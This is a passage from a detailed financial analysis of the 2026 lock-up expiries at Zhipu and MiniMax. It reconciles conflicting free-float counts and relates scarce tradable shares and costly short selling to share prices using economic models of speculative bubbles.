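The founders and directors were barred from selling for an additional year. Most of their shares are unlisted Class B shares. Zhao's and Zhou's holdings, and part of Yun's, consist of options they had not yet exercised.

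The change mattered for July because it affected miHoYo and IDG, which together held 25.8 million shares, or 8.2% of the company, compared with the cornerstones' 16.5 million. Without it, Chapter 18C would have kept them from selling until January 2027. But the new date covers only the exchange's rules, and according to a footnote to the list, the Pathfinder SIIs had also given voluntary undertakings. They could sell from 9 July if they signed the six-month version, but may have had to wait until as late as October if they signed the Stock Connect version.

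Before MiniMax listed, investors who had read the terms could have predicted that its lock-ups would probably be shortened, as they were in March. The company had disclosed that the lock-ups would shorten if it passed the revenue test. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2025 was about US$53 million, well over the threshold, and only the audited accounts were still needed.

### The calendar

The table shows the last day on which each class of holder could not sell, as the dates stood after MiniMax's change of status.

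| Class of holder | Zhipu | MiniMax |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Other buyers in the offering | no lock-up | no lock-up |
| Cornerstone investors | 7 July 2026 (contract) | 8 July 2026 (contract) |
| Pathfinder SIIs | 7 January 2027 (Chinese law) | 8 July 2026 (Chapter 18C), or later if their voluntary undertaking runs longer |
| Other pre-IPO investors | 7 January 2027 (Chinese law) | 8 July 2026 for the larger group; 8 October 2026 at the latest for the smaller (voluntary undertakings) |
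| Founders and key staff | 7 January 2027 (Chinese law and Chapter 18C) | 8 January 2027 (Chapter 18C) |

Published lock-up expiry dates often differ by a day, for two reasons. The lock-ups run from the first day of trading, which HKEX's *Trading Arrangement Notices* set a day earlier for Zhipu than for MiniMax. The companies also publish the last locked day, while news reports tend to give the first day holders can sell. 李, for example, gave 8 July for Zhipu and 9 July for MiniMax. So 8 July can mean either Zhipu's first unlocked day or MiniMax's last locked day.

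The July release was much broader at MiniMax than at Zhipu, although counts of the MiniMax shares that came free vary.

### What a locked-up holder could still do

Under the Chapter 18C lock-up, MiniMax's founders and Pathfinder SIIs promised not to sell their shares, agree to sell them later, or give anyone an option or other right over them.

A holder may pledge locked shares to a bank as security for a genuine commercial loan, provided that it tells the company immediately. If the lender indicates that it will sell the shares, the holder must tell the company again, and the company must then inform the exchange and the public. A founder can therefore raise cash from locked shares without selling them, but the lender may take them if the founder defaults.

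MiniMax's controlling shareholders accepted stricter terms in their agreement with the underwriters, which also bars them from lending shares or using swaps. A swap would let a founder keep the shares but pass their gains and losses to someone else, and so avoid the risk of a price fall. The shareholders may still buy more shares on the market and resell those.

The lending ban had one exception, which allowed MiniMax Matrix, one of Yan's vehicles, to lend Class A shares under a stock borrowing agreement. Underwriters use such loans to deliver over-allotted shares before the company has issued them, then return the borrowed shares. The loans do not give short sellers a lasting supply of shares to borrow.

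One of Zhipu's cornerstone holdings was tied to swaps from the beginning. Mainland investors cannot buy directly into a Hong Kong IPO, so some go through a broker. CICC Financial Trading, part of the investment bank CICC, bought 602,600 Zhipu shares as a cornerstone for clients of the fund manager Perseverance. CICC owned the shares, while the clients provided the money and took all the gains and losses. The lock-up applied to CICC's holding until 7 July, and the decision to hold or sell afterwards depended on clients who are not named in the list of cornerstones.

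Brokers also bought Zhipu shares for mainland clients outside the cornerstone group, and these shares had no lock-up. Huatai Capital Investment, for example, received 147,600 of them. Its clients could end their swaps at any time, and Huatai would then sell the shares on the market. Until then, it could lend the shares if it could recall them when needed. Such shares were among the few that a short seller might have been able to borrow before July, but Huatai's holding was only 0.03% of the company.

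MiniMax itself was also barred from issuing new shares, or agreeing to issue any, for six months after listing, except in the offering and in a few other cases such as staff share awards. That period ended on 8 July, two days before MiniMax announced its placing.

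## How many shares could trade before and after July

Before July, the only tradable Zhipu and MiniMax shares were those that investors other than cornerstones had bought in the offerings, about 17.4 million at Zhipu and 17.1 million at MiniMax. Figures in company filings give the same free floats, 4% and 5%, that HSBC estimated in May. Counts of the shares released in July agree for Zhipu, but range from 107 million to about 205 million for MiniMax.

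### MiniMax's 5%

The banks must have fully used both of their options to enlarge the offering, because only then do the share counts match. MiniMax would have sold 33,577,240 shares, which, added to the 280,058,068 it had before the offering, gives 313,635,308, exactly the total it reported in March.

The next step is to subtract the cornerstones' shares. Their investments are reported in dollars, and Alibaba's holding can be used to check the conversion into shares. Alibaba had 38,247,987 shares before the listing and 39,662,627 on 30 June, according to etnet. If it made no other trades, its US$30 million bought 1,414,640 shares. At that rate, the US$350 million from all 14 cornerstones bought 16.5 million. Pandaily's *MiniMax Launches IPO, Set to List on HKEX on January 9* puts the total at about US$349 million, but using that figure changes the free float by only about a hundredth of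 a percentage point.

That leaves 17.1 million tradable shares, or 5.4% of the company. The founders and the two other executive directors held another 91.5 million shares (29.2%), including shares under option, all locked until January 2027. The remaining 205.1 million shares, or 65.4%, match the 65% that HSBC described as locked until 8 July.

The table divides MiniMax's shares by holder, as they stood just before the July expiry.

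| Holder | Shares (million) | Part of company | Counts towards public float |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Other buyers in the offering | 17.1 | 5.4% | yes |
| Cornerstones except Alibaba | 15.1 | 4.8% | yes |
| Alibaba, old and new shares | 39.7 | 12.6% | no |
| Other pre-IPO investors | 134.8 | 43.0% | yes |
| Staff vehicle | 20.9 | 6.7% | yes |
| Founders' vehicles | 86.1 | 27.5% | no |

HSBC's 65% total is correct, but Yu and Vishnoi were wrong to attribute all of it to cornerstone investors and employees. Those two groups held only about 10% of the company, excluding the directors' options. Pre-IPO investors such as Alibaba, miHoYo and Tencent held the other 55%.

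The 5.4% figure is based on the assumption that the 57 million shares whose lock-up was tied to Stock Connect were still locked, as 李's count of under 6% implies.

### Why Zhipu's free float appeared as both 2.67% and 4%

Caixin's *智谱IPO禁售期满反升13% 如何看待港股解禁潮？* (2026) put Zhipu's free float before the lock-up expired at 2.67% of the company, while HSBC's figure was 4%. The over-allotment option accounts for the whole difference.

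| | Without over-allotment | With over-allotment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shares sold in the offering | 37,419,500 | 43,032,400 |
| Less cornerstones' shares | 25,681,600 | 25,681,600 |
| Tradable shares | 11,737,900 | 17,350,800 |
| All shares in issue | 440,230,190 | 445,843,090 |
| Free float | 2.67% | 3.89% |

Knowledge Atlas Technology announced on 4 February that its banks had used the option in full, and it expected the 5,612,900 new shares to start trading on 9 February. (A later company notice gives 5,623,900, but only the smaller number fits the company's share total.) Caixin's 2.67% was therefore five months out of date by July. The same article puts the release at 5.76% of the company, which is correct only if the total includes the new shares. Without them it would be 5.83%, so the article's two percentages use different share counts.

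The 2.67% figure may be too low even for January. The banks had sold the extra shares in the offering, to investors who agreed to receive some of their shares late, and used the option to deliver those shares. Knowledge Atlas Technology does not name these investors. If they were cornerstones, who could not sell before July, the other buyers would have had all 17.4 million tradable shares from the first day. If they were ordinary buyers, they received 5.6 million of those shares only in February.

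The bank responsible for stabilising the price also temporarily took 722,600 shares off the market, at least 4% and possibly 6% of the tradable total. It bought them at or just below the offer price on the first day and had resold them all by 2 February, for between HK$190.70 and HK$262.00 each.

HSBC's three figures for Zhipu (4% tradable, 6% with cornerstones and 40% locked until 2027) add up to only half of the company because they leave out unlisted shares. Including unlisted shares also changes which company had the smaller free float. Zhipu's was smaller than MiniMax's as a percentage of all shares, but slightly larger as a percentage of listed shares (7.8% of Zhipu's H shares against 7.3% of MiniMax's Class A shares). Market value counts every share, listed or not, so the percentage of all shares is the better measure of how much value depended on a few trades.

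### Zhipu's release

Only the cornerstone investors' 25,681,600 shares were released at Zhipu. Caixin's *智谱基石解禁首日涨13% 近七成解禁股份对应投资者表态长期持有* (2026) reported that the number of tradable shares grew to 3.2 times its earlier size. The other Caixin article described the same change as an increase of 2.2 times. Both figures use a starting count of 11.7 million tradable shares, which excludes the over-allotment.

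The number of tradable Zhipu shares grew 2.5-fold, from the correct starting point of 17.4 million to 43.0 million. Those 43.0 million shares are all the shares Zhipu sold in its offering, and they make up 9.65% of the company.

### The rival counts for MiniMax

The MiniMax shares released in July made up between 47% and 49% of the company by most published counts. Caixin reported more than 48%. 鲍 gives about 49% in *解禁日“不跌反涨”近13%后，智谱折价配售315亿港元*, an article for the financial news site Wallstreetcn, and says the release covered cornerstone investors and some pre-IPO investors. Chan (2026), in *Zhipu AI, MiniMax shares to test Hong Kong market as lock-ups end*, counted 150 million of 314 million shares, or 47.8%.

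The lock-up terms support these figures. Shareholders with 137.0 million older shares had agreed not to sell for six months. Adding the cornerstone investors' 16.5 million gives 153.5 million, or 48.9% of the company.

This agreement is slightly less reassuring than it looks, because a mistaken calculation would also give 49%. The six-month undertakings covered 48.92% of the shares that existed before the listing. Someone who applied that percentage to the whole company would have forgotten both the cornerstones and the new shares, but those two mistakes cancel out almost exactly.

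A smaller uncertainty is which of the two voluntary undertakings the staff vehicle signed. The vehicle holds 5.4 million shares for options belonging to three executive directors, and Chapter 18C kept those shares locked until January 2027. The release was 148.1 million shares, or 47.2%, if the vehicle signed the six-month version, and the full 153.5 million if it signed the Stock Connect version.

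HSBC's 65% is larger mainly because it includes the Stock Connect group, whose lock-up could last until October. Excluding that group reduces the 205.1 million shares to between 148.1 million and 153.5 million, depending on how the staff vehicle is treated. HSBC's figure is a fair count of the shares that were locked in May and not held by founders or directors, but it overstates how many shares could be sold on 9 July.

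李 reported a much smaller release of 107 million shares, or 34.25%. The lock-up terms don't explain why this figure differs from the others. It is 46.1 million shares below 153.5 million, a gap that matches both the combined older holdings of Alibaba and IDG and the combined holdings of the staff vehicle, miHoYo and Tencent. With dozens of shareholders, such matches are easy to find, so they are weak evidence of what caused the gap.

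Other figures in 李's article also fit the smaller count poorly. 李 valued the two companies' releases at nearly HK$100 billion in total, but the separate values in the article, about HK$45 billion for Zhipu and nearly HK$40 billion for MiniMax, add up to less than HK$85 billion. At MiniMax's closing price that day of HK$356.80, 153.5 million shares were worth HK$54.8 billion. Adding Zhipu's HK$45 billion gives HK$99.8 billion, so 李 may have used the larger count for the total.

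| Count of MiniMax's release | Shares (million) | Part of company | Holders that would explain it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HSBC, in Yu and Vishnoi | about 205 | 65% | everyone except ordinary buyers, founders and directors |
| 鲍 | about 154 | about 49% | cornerstones and the six-month group |
| Caixin | more than 150 | more than 48% | cornerstones and the six-month group |
| Chan | 150 | 47.8% | probably the same, rounded or without the directors' options |
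| 李 | 107 | 34.25% | unknown |

(The share counts for HSBC, 鲍 and Caixin follow from their percentages.) Subtracting Alibaba's and the staff vehicle's shares from HSBC's figure leaves 149.9 million, which would also account for Chan's total, so the holders cannot be identified from that total alone. The best estimate remains 148 million to 154 million shares, because it follows directly from the undertakings.

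The number of tradable MiniMax shares grew about sevenfold by 李's figure and thirteenfold by HSBC's. The choice of figure doesn't change how MiniMax's release compares with Zhipu's.

| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tradable before the expiry | 17.4 million (3.9%) | 17.1 million (5.4%) |
| Released in July | 25.7 million (5.76%) | 148–154 million (47–49%) |
| Tradable after the expiry | 43.0 million (9.65%) | 165–171 million (53–54%) |
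| Growth in tradable shares | 2.5 times | about 10 times |

These totals leave out the new shares that both companies issued later in July. They also count every share that its owner was allowed to sell, even if a sale was unlikely. Alibaba, for example, had business reasons to keep its 39.7 million MiniMax shares, which could account for a quarter of the MiniMax shares released if Alibaba's older shares were in the six-month group. Index providers make their own deductions for such holders.

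The two releases differed less in value than in number of shares, because Zhipu's shares cost about five times as much as MiniMax's. At the closing prices of 2 July, Zhipu's release was worth HK$45.0 billion and MiniMax's about HK$53 billion to HK$55 billion. But MiniMax's release was far larger relative to the shares that could already trade, which were worth HK$6.1 billion at MiniMax and HK$30.4 billion at Zhipu.

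### Publicly held but locked

The public float includes locked shares, so about four-fifths of MiniMax's Class A shares counted as publicly held in the months when only about 5% of the company's shares could trade.

MiniMax had 232.5 million Class A shares. Its public float excluded 5.0 million held by a founder's vehicle and 39.7 million held by Alibaba, which is a connected person because it owns more than 10% of the company. The remaining 187.9 million shares, or 80.8% of Class A, counted as public float, but only one in eleven of them could trade. The float included the shares of the staff vehicle and of nearly all the pre-IPO and cornerstone investors.

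The two percentages also have different bases, because the free-float figure counts the founders' 81.1 million Class B shares in the company's total and the public-float calculation excludes them. Even as a percentage of Class A shares alone, the free float was only 7.3%, so the lock-ups explain most of the gap.

The end of a lock-up does not change the public float, because no shares change owner. On 9 July, MiniMax's free float rose from 5.4% to more than half of the company, while its public float stayed at 80.8% of Class A shares until somebody bought or sold shares.

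Zhipu's position was similar. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate* (2026) lists 10.0 million of the 221.3 million H shares as held by the controlling group. At most, the other 211.3 million could count as public, since some may belong to other connected holders. They make up 47.4% of the company, about twelve times the free float before July.

### The exchange's minimums

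The exchange sets a minimum for each measure. For large companies, the public-float minimum is either a fixed percentage or the percentage that would make the publicly held shares worth a set amount, whichever is higher. This minimum was 12% of Class A shares at MiniMax and 10% at Zhipu.

Zhipu's 10% minimum public float is calculated on all its issued shares, both listed and unlisted. Its January return, filed under the name Knowledge Atlas Technology, gives the minimum as a percentage of the class that includes the H shares, and lists H shares and unlisted shares as two types of ordinary shares within that class. The company's July notice also refers to 10% of all issued shares. Zhipu therefore needed about 44.0 million publicly held H shares at listing.

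Each company was worth about HK$51 billion at its offer price, so it could meet the HK$600 million free-float minimum with 1.2% of its shares.

| At listing | Zhipu | MiniMax |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public float required | 44.0 million shares | 27.4 million shares |
| Public float | up to 205.7 million | about 183.5 million |
| Free float required | HK$600 million (5.2 million shares) | HK$600 million (3.6 million shares) |
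| Free float, before over-allotment | HK$1.36 billion (11.7 million shares) | HK$2.09 billion (12.7 million shares) |

Both companies passed both tests easily, but they passed the public-float test only because locked shares count towards it. If the exchange had counted only tradable shares, both would have fallen far short, even with the over-allotment shares included. Zhipu would still have been slightly short after the July release, when its 43.0 million tradable shares made up 9.65% of the company.

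## How a small free float can raise a share price

Economists who link scarcity to high prices argue that a small free float raises a share price only if investors disagree about the company's value and those who think the price is too high have trouble selling short. If everyone agreed that a company was worth HK$100 a share, the price would be close to HK$100 whether 5 million or 50 million shares could trade. Zhipu and MiniMax met both conditions in May 2026. Borrowing their shares was very expensive, but the fees were small compared with the price moves that followed, so they were probably not the only thing that deterred sceptics from selling short.

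### Optimists set the price

Edward Miller, an economist at the University of New Orleans, published the basic argument in 1977 and restated it in a chapter of Fabozzi's *Short Selling* (2004). Most investors never own shares in any given company. A company with 10 million shares needs only 100,000 owners if each buys 100, so the price depends on what the 100,000 most eager investors will pay. Investors who value the shares less don't buy them, and how much less they value them doesn't affect the price. Miller compares this to the art market, where the price of a print with a hundred copies depends on the hundred or so people who want it most.

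Take the invented company with 100 million shares again, and suppose that its possible investors fall into four groups.

| Group | Value they put on a share | Most shares they would hold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enthusiasts | HK$200 | 6 million |
| Moderates | HK$120 | 20 million |
| Cautious buyers | HK$80 | 40 million |
| Sceptics | HK$40 | none at these prices |

With a 5% free float, the enthusiasts can hold all 5 million tradable shares, and the price is HK$200. With a 50% float, 50 million shares are tradable. The enthusiasts and moderates want only 26 million between them, so the price has to fall to HK$80 to attract the cautious buyers. The company's market value drops from HK$20 billion to HK$8 billion, even though no investor has changed their view of what the company is worth.

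Short selling has the same effect as a larger float. When a sceptic borrows a share and sells it, the buyer owns it but the lender still counts it as an investment, so one share now counts as two in investors' holdings. If the sceptics borrow and sell 4 million of the 5 million tradable shares, other investors have to hold 9 million in total. That is more than the enthusiasts want, so the price falls to HK$120 even though no lock-up has ended.

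The 50% case assumes that the owners of the newly tradable shares are willing to sell at these prices. Any owners who value their shares at HK$200 and keep them are in effect extra enthusiasts. Miller notes that even a founder who is optimistic about the company may sell to a less optimistic buyer, to spread the risk of having most of their wealth in one company.

Miller's conclusion does not hold in every model. Battalio and Schultz, in *Options and the Bubble*, describe one by Diamond and Verrecchia in which buyers know that sceptics are missing from the market and offer less, so prices are not too high on average. Bai, Chang and Wang (2006), in *Asset Prices Under Short-Sale Constraints*, argue that the effect depends on why investors sell short. Keeping out those who want to reduce their own risk raises the price, but keeping out those who have private information leaves everyone else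 less certain about the company, which can lower the price.

The evidence from large samples of shares is divided too. Researchers often measure disagreement by how widely analysts' profit forecasts differ. If Miller is right, shares with more disagreement should be overpriced and earn lower returns afterwards. *Price of Analyst Disagreement* (2026) lists a series of studies that found the opposite and others that support him.

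### Paying for the chance to resell

In Miller's account, a share's price is what the most optimistic buyers think it is worth. *Asset Float and Speculative Bubbles*, a 2006 paper by Hong, Scheinkman and Xiong about the dot-com boom, showed how buyers might pay even more than their own estimate because they expect to sell later to someone more optimistic.

Suppose two groups of investors both think a share is worth HK$100 today. They know that after next month's news one group will value it at HK$130 and the other at HK$70, but nobody knows which group will be which. Holding a lot of one company's shares is risky, so a group that has to hold every tradable share wants a discount. Suppose this discount is HK$6 a share with a 5% float and HK$60 with a 50% float, because the group would have to hold ten times as many shares.

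With the 5% float, the keener group will buy all the shares next month at HK$124, which is HK$130 minus the HK$6 discount. Both groups expect this, so they will pay HK$124 today for a share that neither values at more than HK$100. With the 50% float, the keener group will pay only HK$70, which is also today's price.

Speculation explains only part of this difference. If the two groups agreed about the news, they would split the shares, and each would need only half the discount. The price would then be HK$97 with the small float and HK$70 with the large one. So the chance to resell to a more optimistic buyer adds HK$27 when the float is small and nothing when it is large.

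Hong and colleagues call this extra the resale option. When both groups start with the same opinion, its value is the average of

max(l − Q/(ητ), 0),

where l is the first group's later valuation minus the second's, Q is the number of tradable shares, η is how much risk each group can bear, and τ is how certain investors are of their estimates. In the example, l is either 60 or −60, and Q/(ητ) is 6 with the small float. The first outcome gives 54 and the second gives zero, which averages 27. A larger Q raises the gap in opinion that is needed before the option pays anything.

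In the formula, the float matters only relative to η. If new investors arrive who can bear more risk, they can absorb additional shares without the price falling.

To see how large the effects could be, Hong and colleagues tried numbers chosen to resemble the Nasdaq boom. They assumed that a bubble made up 80% of the starting price and varied how much of the bubble came from the optimism Miller described and how much from the resale option.

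| Growth in tradable shares | Price change if the bubble is all optimism | Half optimism, half resale option | All resale option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 times | −4% | −5% | −8% |
| 2 times | −7% | −15% | −23% |
| 2.5 times | −11% | −30% | −45% |
| 3 times | −15% | −51% | −65% |
| 4 times | −22% | −76% | −79% |
| 5 times | −29% | −80% | −80% |

They preferred the middle column because it also matched the declines in trading and volatility after the dot-com crash. Zhipu's tradable shares grew 2.5 times in July 2026, which corresponds to a 30% fall in that column. MiniMax's grew about ten times, and a fivefold increase is already enough to remove almost all of the bubble. The 80% is an assumption, and nobody knows the true figure for either company, so these results are not forecasts. They are more useful for comparing the two companies. If scarcity was propping up both prices to a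 similar degree, MiniMax's had much further to fall.

Investors know lock-up dates in advance, so a price fall on the day itself is puzzling. Hong and colleagues attribute the fall to investors' overconfidence. Each group of investors thinks insiders are clever and therefore share its view. Optimists expect insiders to keep their shares, and the price drops when insiders sell more than expected. If investors had judged the insiders correctly, the price would have fallen earlier.

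The resale option is hard to test on ordinary shares because nobody can observe what a company is worth. *The Chinese Warrants Bubble* (Xiong, 2011) studies a case where the true value was clear. Between 2005 and 2008, more than a dozen Chinese put warrants, which pay out if a share falls below a set price, were almost certain to expire worthless because the shares were trading so far above that price. Investors still paid substantial sums for them, and each warrant changed hands more than three times a day on average. The expected payout can hardly explain what buyers paid. This is good evidence that disagreement and limits on short selling can sustain a price far above value, but it doesn't show that they did so for a growing company such as Zhipu.

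### The dot-com lock-ups

The closest historical parallel is the American internet boom. *DotCom Mania*, a 2003 study by Ofek and Richardson, examined some 400 internet companies. Their shares returned over 1,000% between early 1998 and February 2000, then lost all of that gain by the end of 2000. Many had listed recently, and most of their shares were locked up.

Ofek and Richardson argued that sceptics could not short enough internet shares to hold prices down. In February 2000, short sellers had sold an average of 2.8% of internet companies' shares, compared with 1.8% of other companies' shares, and internet shares cost about one percentage point a year more to borrow. The median institutional holding was 26% of an internet company's shares, against 40% for other companies, which suggests that private investors had more influence on internet share prices.

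Ofek and Richardson called a lock-up the most stringent short-sale limit, since it stops people from selling even the shares they own. Short sellers had sold an average of 3.4% of the shares in internet companies whose lock-ups had ended, compared with 1.5% in those still under lock-up. This fits the idea that more tradable shares make short selling easier. But it compares different companies on one date, and short sellers may have been more interested in the older companies anyway. Internet shares also tended to underperform other internet shares after their lock-ups ended, by as much as 33% over six months.

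The main objection, from Battalio and Schultz, is that sceptics could also bet against internet shares using options. An investor who buys a put option and sells a call option at the same strike price gains when the share falls, much like a short seller, but without having to borrow shares. Ofek and Richardson had found that option and share prices were often out of line for internet companies, and took this as a sign that short selling was blocked. But their data paired option quotes from just after the market closed with share trades that might have happened well before. When Battalio and Schultz used prices from the same moment and removed quotes at which nobody could have traded, apparent mismatches fell from 22% of quotes to under 1%.

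They also found that betting through options yielded about 99.5% of what an ordinary short sale would have. They concluded that if betting against internet shares was this cheap and few people did it, the overpricing was less obvious at the time than it looks in hindsight.

This is a serious problem for Ofek and Richardson's explanation of the boom as a whole. It is less of a problem when their explanation is applied to newly listed companies, because Battalio and Schultz had data on only 14 internet companies, all with very actively traded options.

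Lamont and Stein offer a different reason for the sceptics' absence. Short positions in Nasdaq shares declined as the index approached its peak, and so did the use of put options relative to calls. If fees had been the obstacle, more investors should have turned to puts. Lamont and Stein think the sceptics were afraid, because a fund that shorts a bubble loses money while the bubble grows, and its clients may withdraw their money before prices fall.

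### Few ways to bet against the shares

Short sellers of MiniMax and Zhipu faced far higher borrowing costs than any dot-com average. In mid-May 2026, borrowing MiniMax shares cost about 39% of their value a year and borrowing Zhipu shares about 27%, according to S3 Partners data reported by Yu and Vishnoi. The normal cost for an easily traded share was 0.25%.

High lending fees can also support a share's price directly, because the owner can collect them by lending it. Hong and colleagues cite a model by Duffie, Garleanu and Pedersen in which investors pay more for a share they expect to lend for a high fee.

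Yu and Vishnoi also reported, from S&P Global data, that short positions were less than 4% of each company's shares. For MiniMax, 4% is 12.5 million shares, or 73% of the shares that could trade. For Zhipu, it is 17.8 million, slightly more than the entire free float. Short positions can exceed the float because someone who buys a borrowed share can lend it out again. The true figures may have been well under 4%, so short sellers could have borrowed nearly all the available shares or only a small part of them.

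Some short selling was possible. GMT Eight's *Retreat of Short Sellers Opens Valuation Window for Hong Kong's AI Leaders* (2026) reported that more than 900,000 MiniMax shares, around 5% of the free float, were sold short on 24 April. By 28 April the daily figure was under 200,000. GMT Eight attributed the decline to investors becoming less pessimistic, but it could equally mean that short sellers were running out of shares to borrow. By 3 June, Smartkarma's *MiniMax (100 HK)* (2026) listed research on a build-up of short positions ahead of the lock-up expiry.

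Investors lacked the alternative that Battalio and Schultz described for American internet shares. Yu and Vishnoi found no options or futures on either company. Since late April, JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley and other banks had issued at least 26 call warrants on each company, which let investors bet on a rise, but hardly any put warrants. Ordinary investors can't bet on a fall by selling new call warrants, because only the issuing banks can create them. Banks that sell calls also usually buy some of the shares to protect themselves against a rise, which would have added to demand for a very small float.

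### A short position from May to July

Someone who shorted both stocks on 14 May would have made a large profit on MiniMax and a large loss on Zhipu. Yu and Vishnoi reported gains from the offer prices that imply share prices of about HK$825 for MiniMax and HK$1,115 for Zhipu.

The closing prices on the last day of each lock-up are derived from 鲍's figures. MiniMax was worth HK$113.7 billion, or about HK$362.50 a share, just before its lock-up expired. Zhipu was worth HK$813.7 billion at the close on 8 July, after rising about 13% that day, which implies a price of about HK$1,615 on 7 July. The table assumes that the borrowing rate stayed at its May level and was charged on the starting price.

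| For each share sold short on 14 May | MiniMax | Zhipu |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sold at | about HK$825 | about HK$1,115 |
| Bought back at | HK$362.50 (8 July) | about HK$1,615 (7 July) |
| Result before fees | gain of HK$462 (56%) | loss of HK$500 (45%) |
| Borrowing fee | HK$48 (39% a year for 55 days) | HK$45 (27% a year for 54 days) |
| Result after fees | gain of HK$414 (50%) | loss of HK$545 (49%) |

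Lenders often charge on the current price instead, which would make the MiniMax fee somewhat lower and the Zhipu fee somewhat higher. Shorting MiniMax would still have made money and shorting Zhipu would still have lost it. The MiniMax fee would have had to be about 370% a year to wipe out the profit, while a short seller who borrowed Zhipu shares for free would still have lost 45%. An investor who shorted equal amounts of each would roughly have broken even.

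Investors in May did not know any of this, so the fee has to be compared with the profit a sceptic might have expected at the time. For the period up to the expiry, the fee came to about 6% of the share price at MiniMax and 4% at Zhipu. An investor who thought MiniMax was 10% too expensive had little reason to short it, especially given the risk. One who thought it was worth half its price, and that it would fall to that level when the lock-up ended, could have expected a profit of about 44% of the share price after the fee.

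If sceptics could have borrowed as many shares as they liked and expected prices to correct in July, borrowing fees alone could have kept MiniMax's shares only about 6% overpriced and Zhipu's about 4%. A larger premium would require another obstacle to short selling, or a correction that sceptics expected much later. Borrowing for a full year at May's rates would have cost 39% of the shares' value for MiniMax and 27% for Zhipu, though sceptics could hope for lower fees after more shares became tradable.

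One likely obstacle was a lack of shares to borrow, since few could trade and not every owner lends. The high fees are a sign that short sellers wanted more shares than lenders were offering. Lenders can also demand their shares back at any time. In an American study that Battalio and Schultz summarise, lenders recalled about 2% of loans in a given month, and the affected short sellers typically needed nine days to find other shares. Finding replacements in Hong Kong would presumably have been harder with so few shares available.

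The risk of a rising price was probably at least as important. Zhipu reached a high of HK$1,993 on 29 May, which would have left the May short seller with a paper loss of 79% after just over two weeks. Caixin Global's *AI Stocks Zhipu, MiniMax Slide as Lock-Up Expirations Near* (2026) gives a closing price of HK$1,097 on 12 June, almost exactly the price at which the short seller had sold. But later that month Zhipu's market value hit HK$1 trillion, or about HK$2,240 a share, according to The Standard's *Chinese AI startups Zhipu, MiniMax face pressure as $50b lock-ups expire*. At that price, the loss would have been larger than the value of the original sale.

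Few funds could have kept such a position open. A broker demands more cash as the losses grow, and a fund that can't pay has to buy the shares back while the price is high. Short sellers fared much better with MiniMax, which was only about 2% above its mid-May price on 29 May and had fallen to HK$396 by 12 June. Short sellers of Zhipu thus had good reason for the fear that Lamont and Stein described, and so did anyone shorting MiniMax in May, since they could not know which of the two stocks would double.

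### Two kinds of scarcity

Yu and Vishnoi quote HSBC analysts, including Ritchie Sun, as writing that listings by competitors would "reduce the scarcity premium" for companies like MiniMax. HSBC's point was that investors who wanted to own a Chinese AI developer had very few to choose from. Three other Chinese AI startups, StepFun, Moonshot AI and Baichuan, were planning to list. HSBC is not known to have made a stronger claim about July.

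The quoted words do not connect the scarcity premium with the lock-ups. Yu and Vishnoi made that connection themselves.

Bush Chu, an investment manager at Aberdeen Investments, came closest to Miller's argument among the investors quoted. He said the valuations of a handful of AI developers had run ahead of their businesses. He described this as common after IPOs in which a large part of the shares is locked up, because the lock-up limits short selling and bearish views take longer to affect the price.

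A shortage of similar companies and a shortage of tradable shares would affect prices at different times. When a rival lists, some enthusiasts move their money to it and demand for MiniMax falls, but the number of MiniMax shares stays the same. A premium caused by a shortage of companies should therefore fade as rivals list, and should not change on 8 or 9 July, when the lock-ups end. The end of a lock-up increases the number of tradable shares overnight, and sceptics may find it easier to borrow shares to sell short. The price move in July would therefore be poor evidence for or against HSBC's argument.

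### The case that the prices were justified

The simplest rival explanation is that investors paid high prices because they expected extraordinary growth. Yu and Vishnoi reported that MiniMax was trading at just over 600 times its yearly sales and Zhipu at 410 times, compared with 1.2 times for the Hang Seng Tech Index. They seem to have swapped the MiniMax and Zhipu figures, because at mid-May prices MiniMax was worth about US$33 billion, roughly 420 times its 2025 revenue, and Zhipu about US$64 billion, roughly 610 times.

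Either ratio would look absurd for a mature company, but last year's sales are a poor guide to the value of a company that may triple them this year. CMB International's *Minimax Group (100 HK)* (2026), a 10 June report with a buy recommendation, has the most detailed forecasts.

| MiniMax | 2025 | 2026 forecast | 2027 forecast | 2028 forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue (US$ million) | 79 | 285 | 743 | 1,748 |
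| Adjusted loss as a percentage of revenue | 317% | 148% | 64% | 19% |
| Mid-May market value as a multiple of revenue | 420 | 116 | 45 | 19 |

The multiples are calculated from the mid-May share price. CMB International based its optimism on MiniMax's range of text, video, speech and music models, its low running costs and its foreign customers. MiniMax's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 41% of the full-year forecast, a reasonable pace for a company growing this fast.

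Yet even these forecasts do not support the May price. CMB International valued MiniMax at 80 times its expected 2026 sales, a higher multiple than it gave the company's global peers. That comes to about US$22.8 billion, or HK$567 a share, nearly a third below the share price four weeks earlier. CMB International also listed the low free float as a risk for shareholders.

Other banks were more hopeful. According to GMT Eight, Citi and Morgan Stanley raised their outlooks for MiniMax in the spring because of its upcoming M3 model and the low cost of Chinese AI, and forecast annual recurring revenue of several billion dollars by 2027. Recurring revenue is a yearly rate based on the latest sales, so in a growing company it is higher than actual revenue. Even allowing for that, these forecasts are far above CMB International's US$743 million for the same year. Miller's theory requires this sort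 of disagreement, which existed even among analysts who liked the company.

Shortly before the lock-up ended, JPMorgan raised its target price for Zhipu from HK$1,800 to HK$2,000 and kept its buy recommendation, as 鲍 reported. It considered Zhipu's new GLM-5.2 model competitive with the best in the world and argued that investors had not fully priced in the growth that might come from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The target implies a market value of about US$114 billion, or more than 400 times Zhipu's revenue even if its sales for the first half of 2026 are doubled to estimate the full year, so almost all of that value depends on future growth.

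JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley also sold call warrants on both companies, so they profited from investors' interest in the shares. Their analysis could still be correct, and Zhipu's revenue was growing fast.

Growth and scarcity can also reinforce each other. Good news about an AI model makes enthusiasts more optimistic, and when they can hold the entire float between them, the price reflects only their opinion. For this reason, prices in Hong and colleagues' model are more volatile when the float is small. The same news might have raised either company's share price by much less if half of its shares had been tradable.

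However, the free float at the time cannot explain why the two share prices moved so differently. It barely changed at either company from mid-May until the lock-ups ended, while Zhipu's price rose by 45% and MiniMax's fell by 56%. Investors may have become more confident in Zhipu's business and less confident in MiniMax's. They may also have sold MiniMax early because its coming release of shares was much larger than Zhipu's, which would be consistent with the scarcity theory.

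## Index buying and share prices before the expiry

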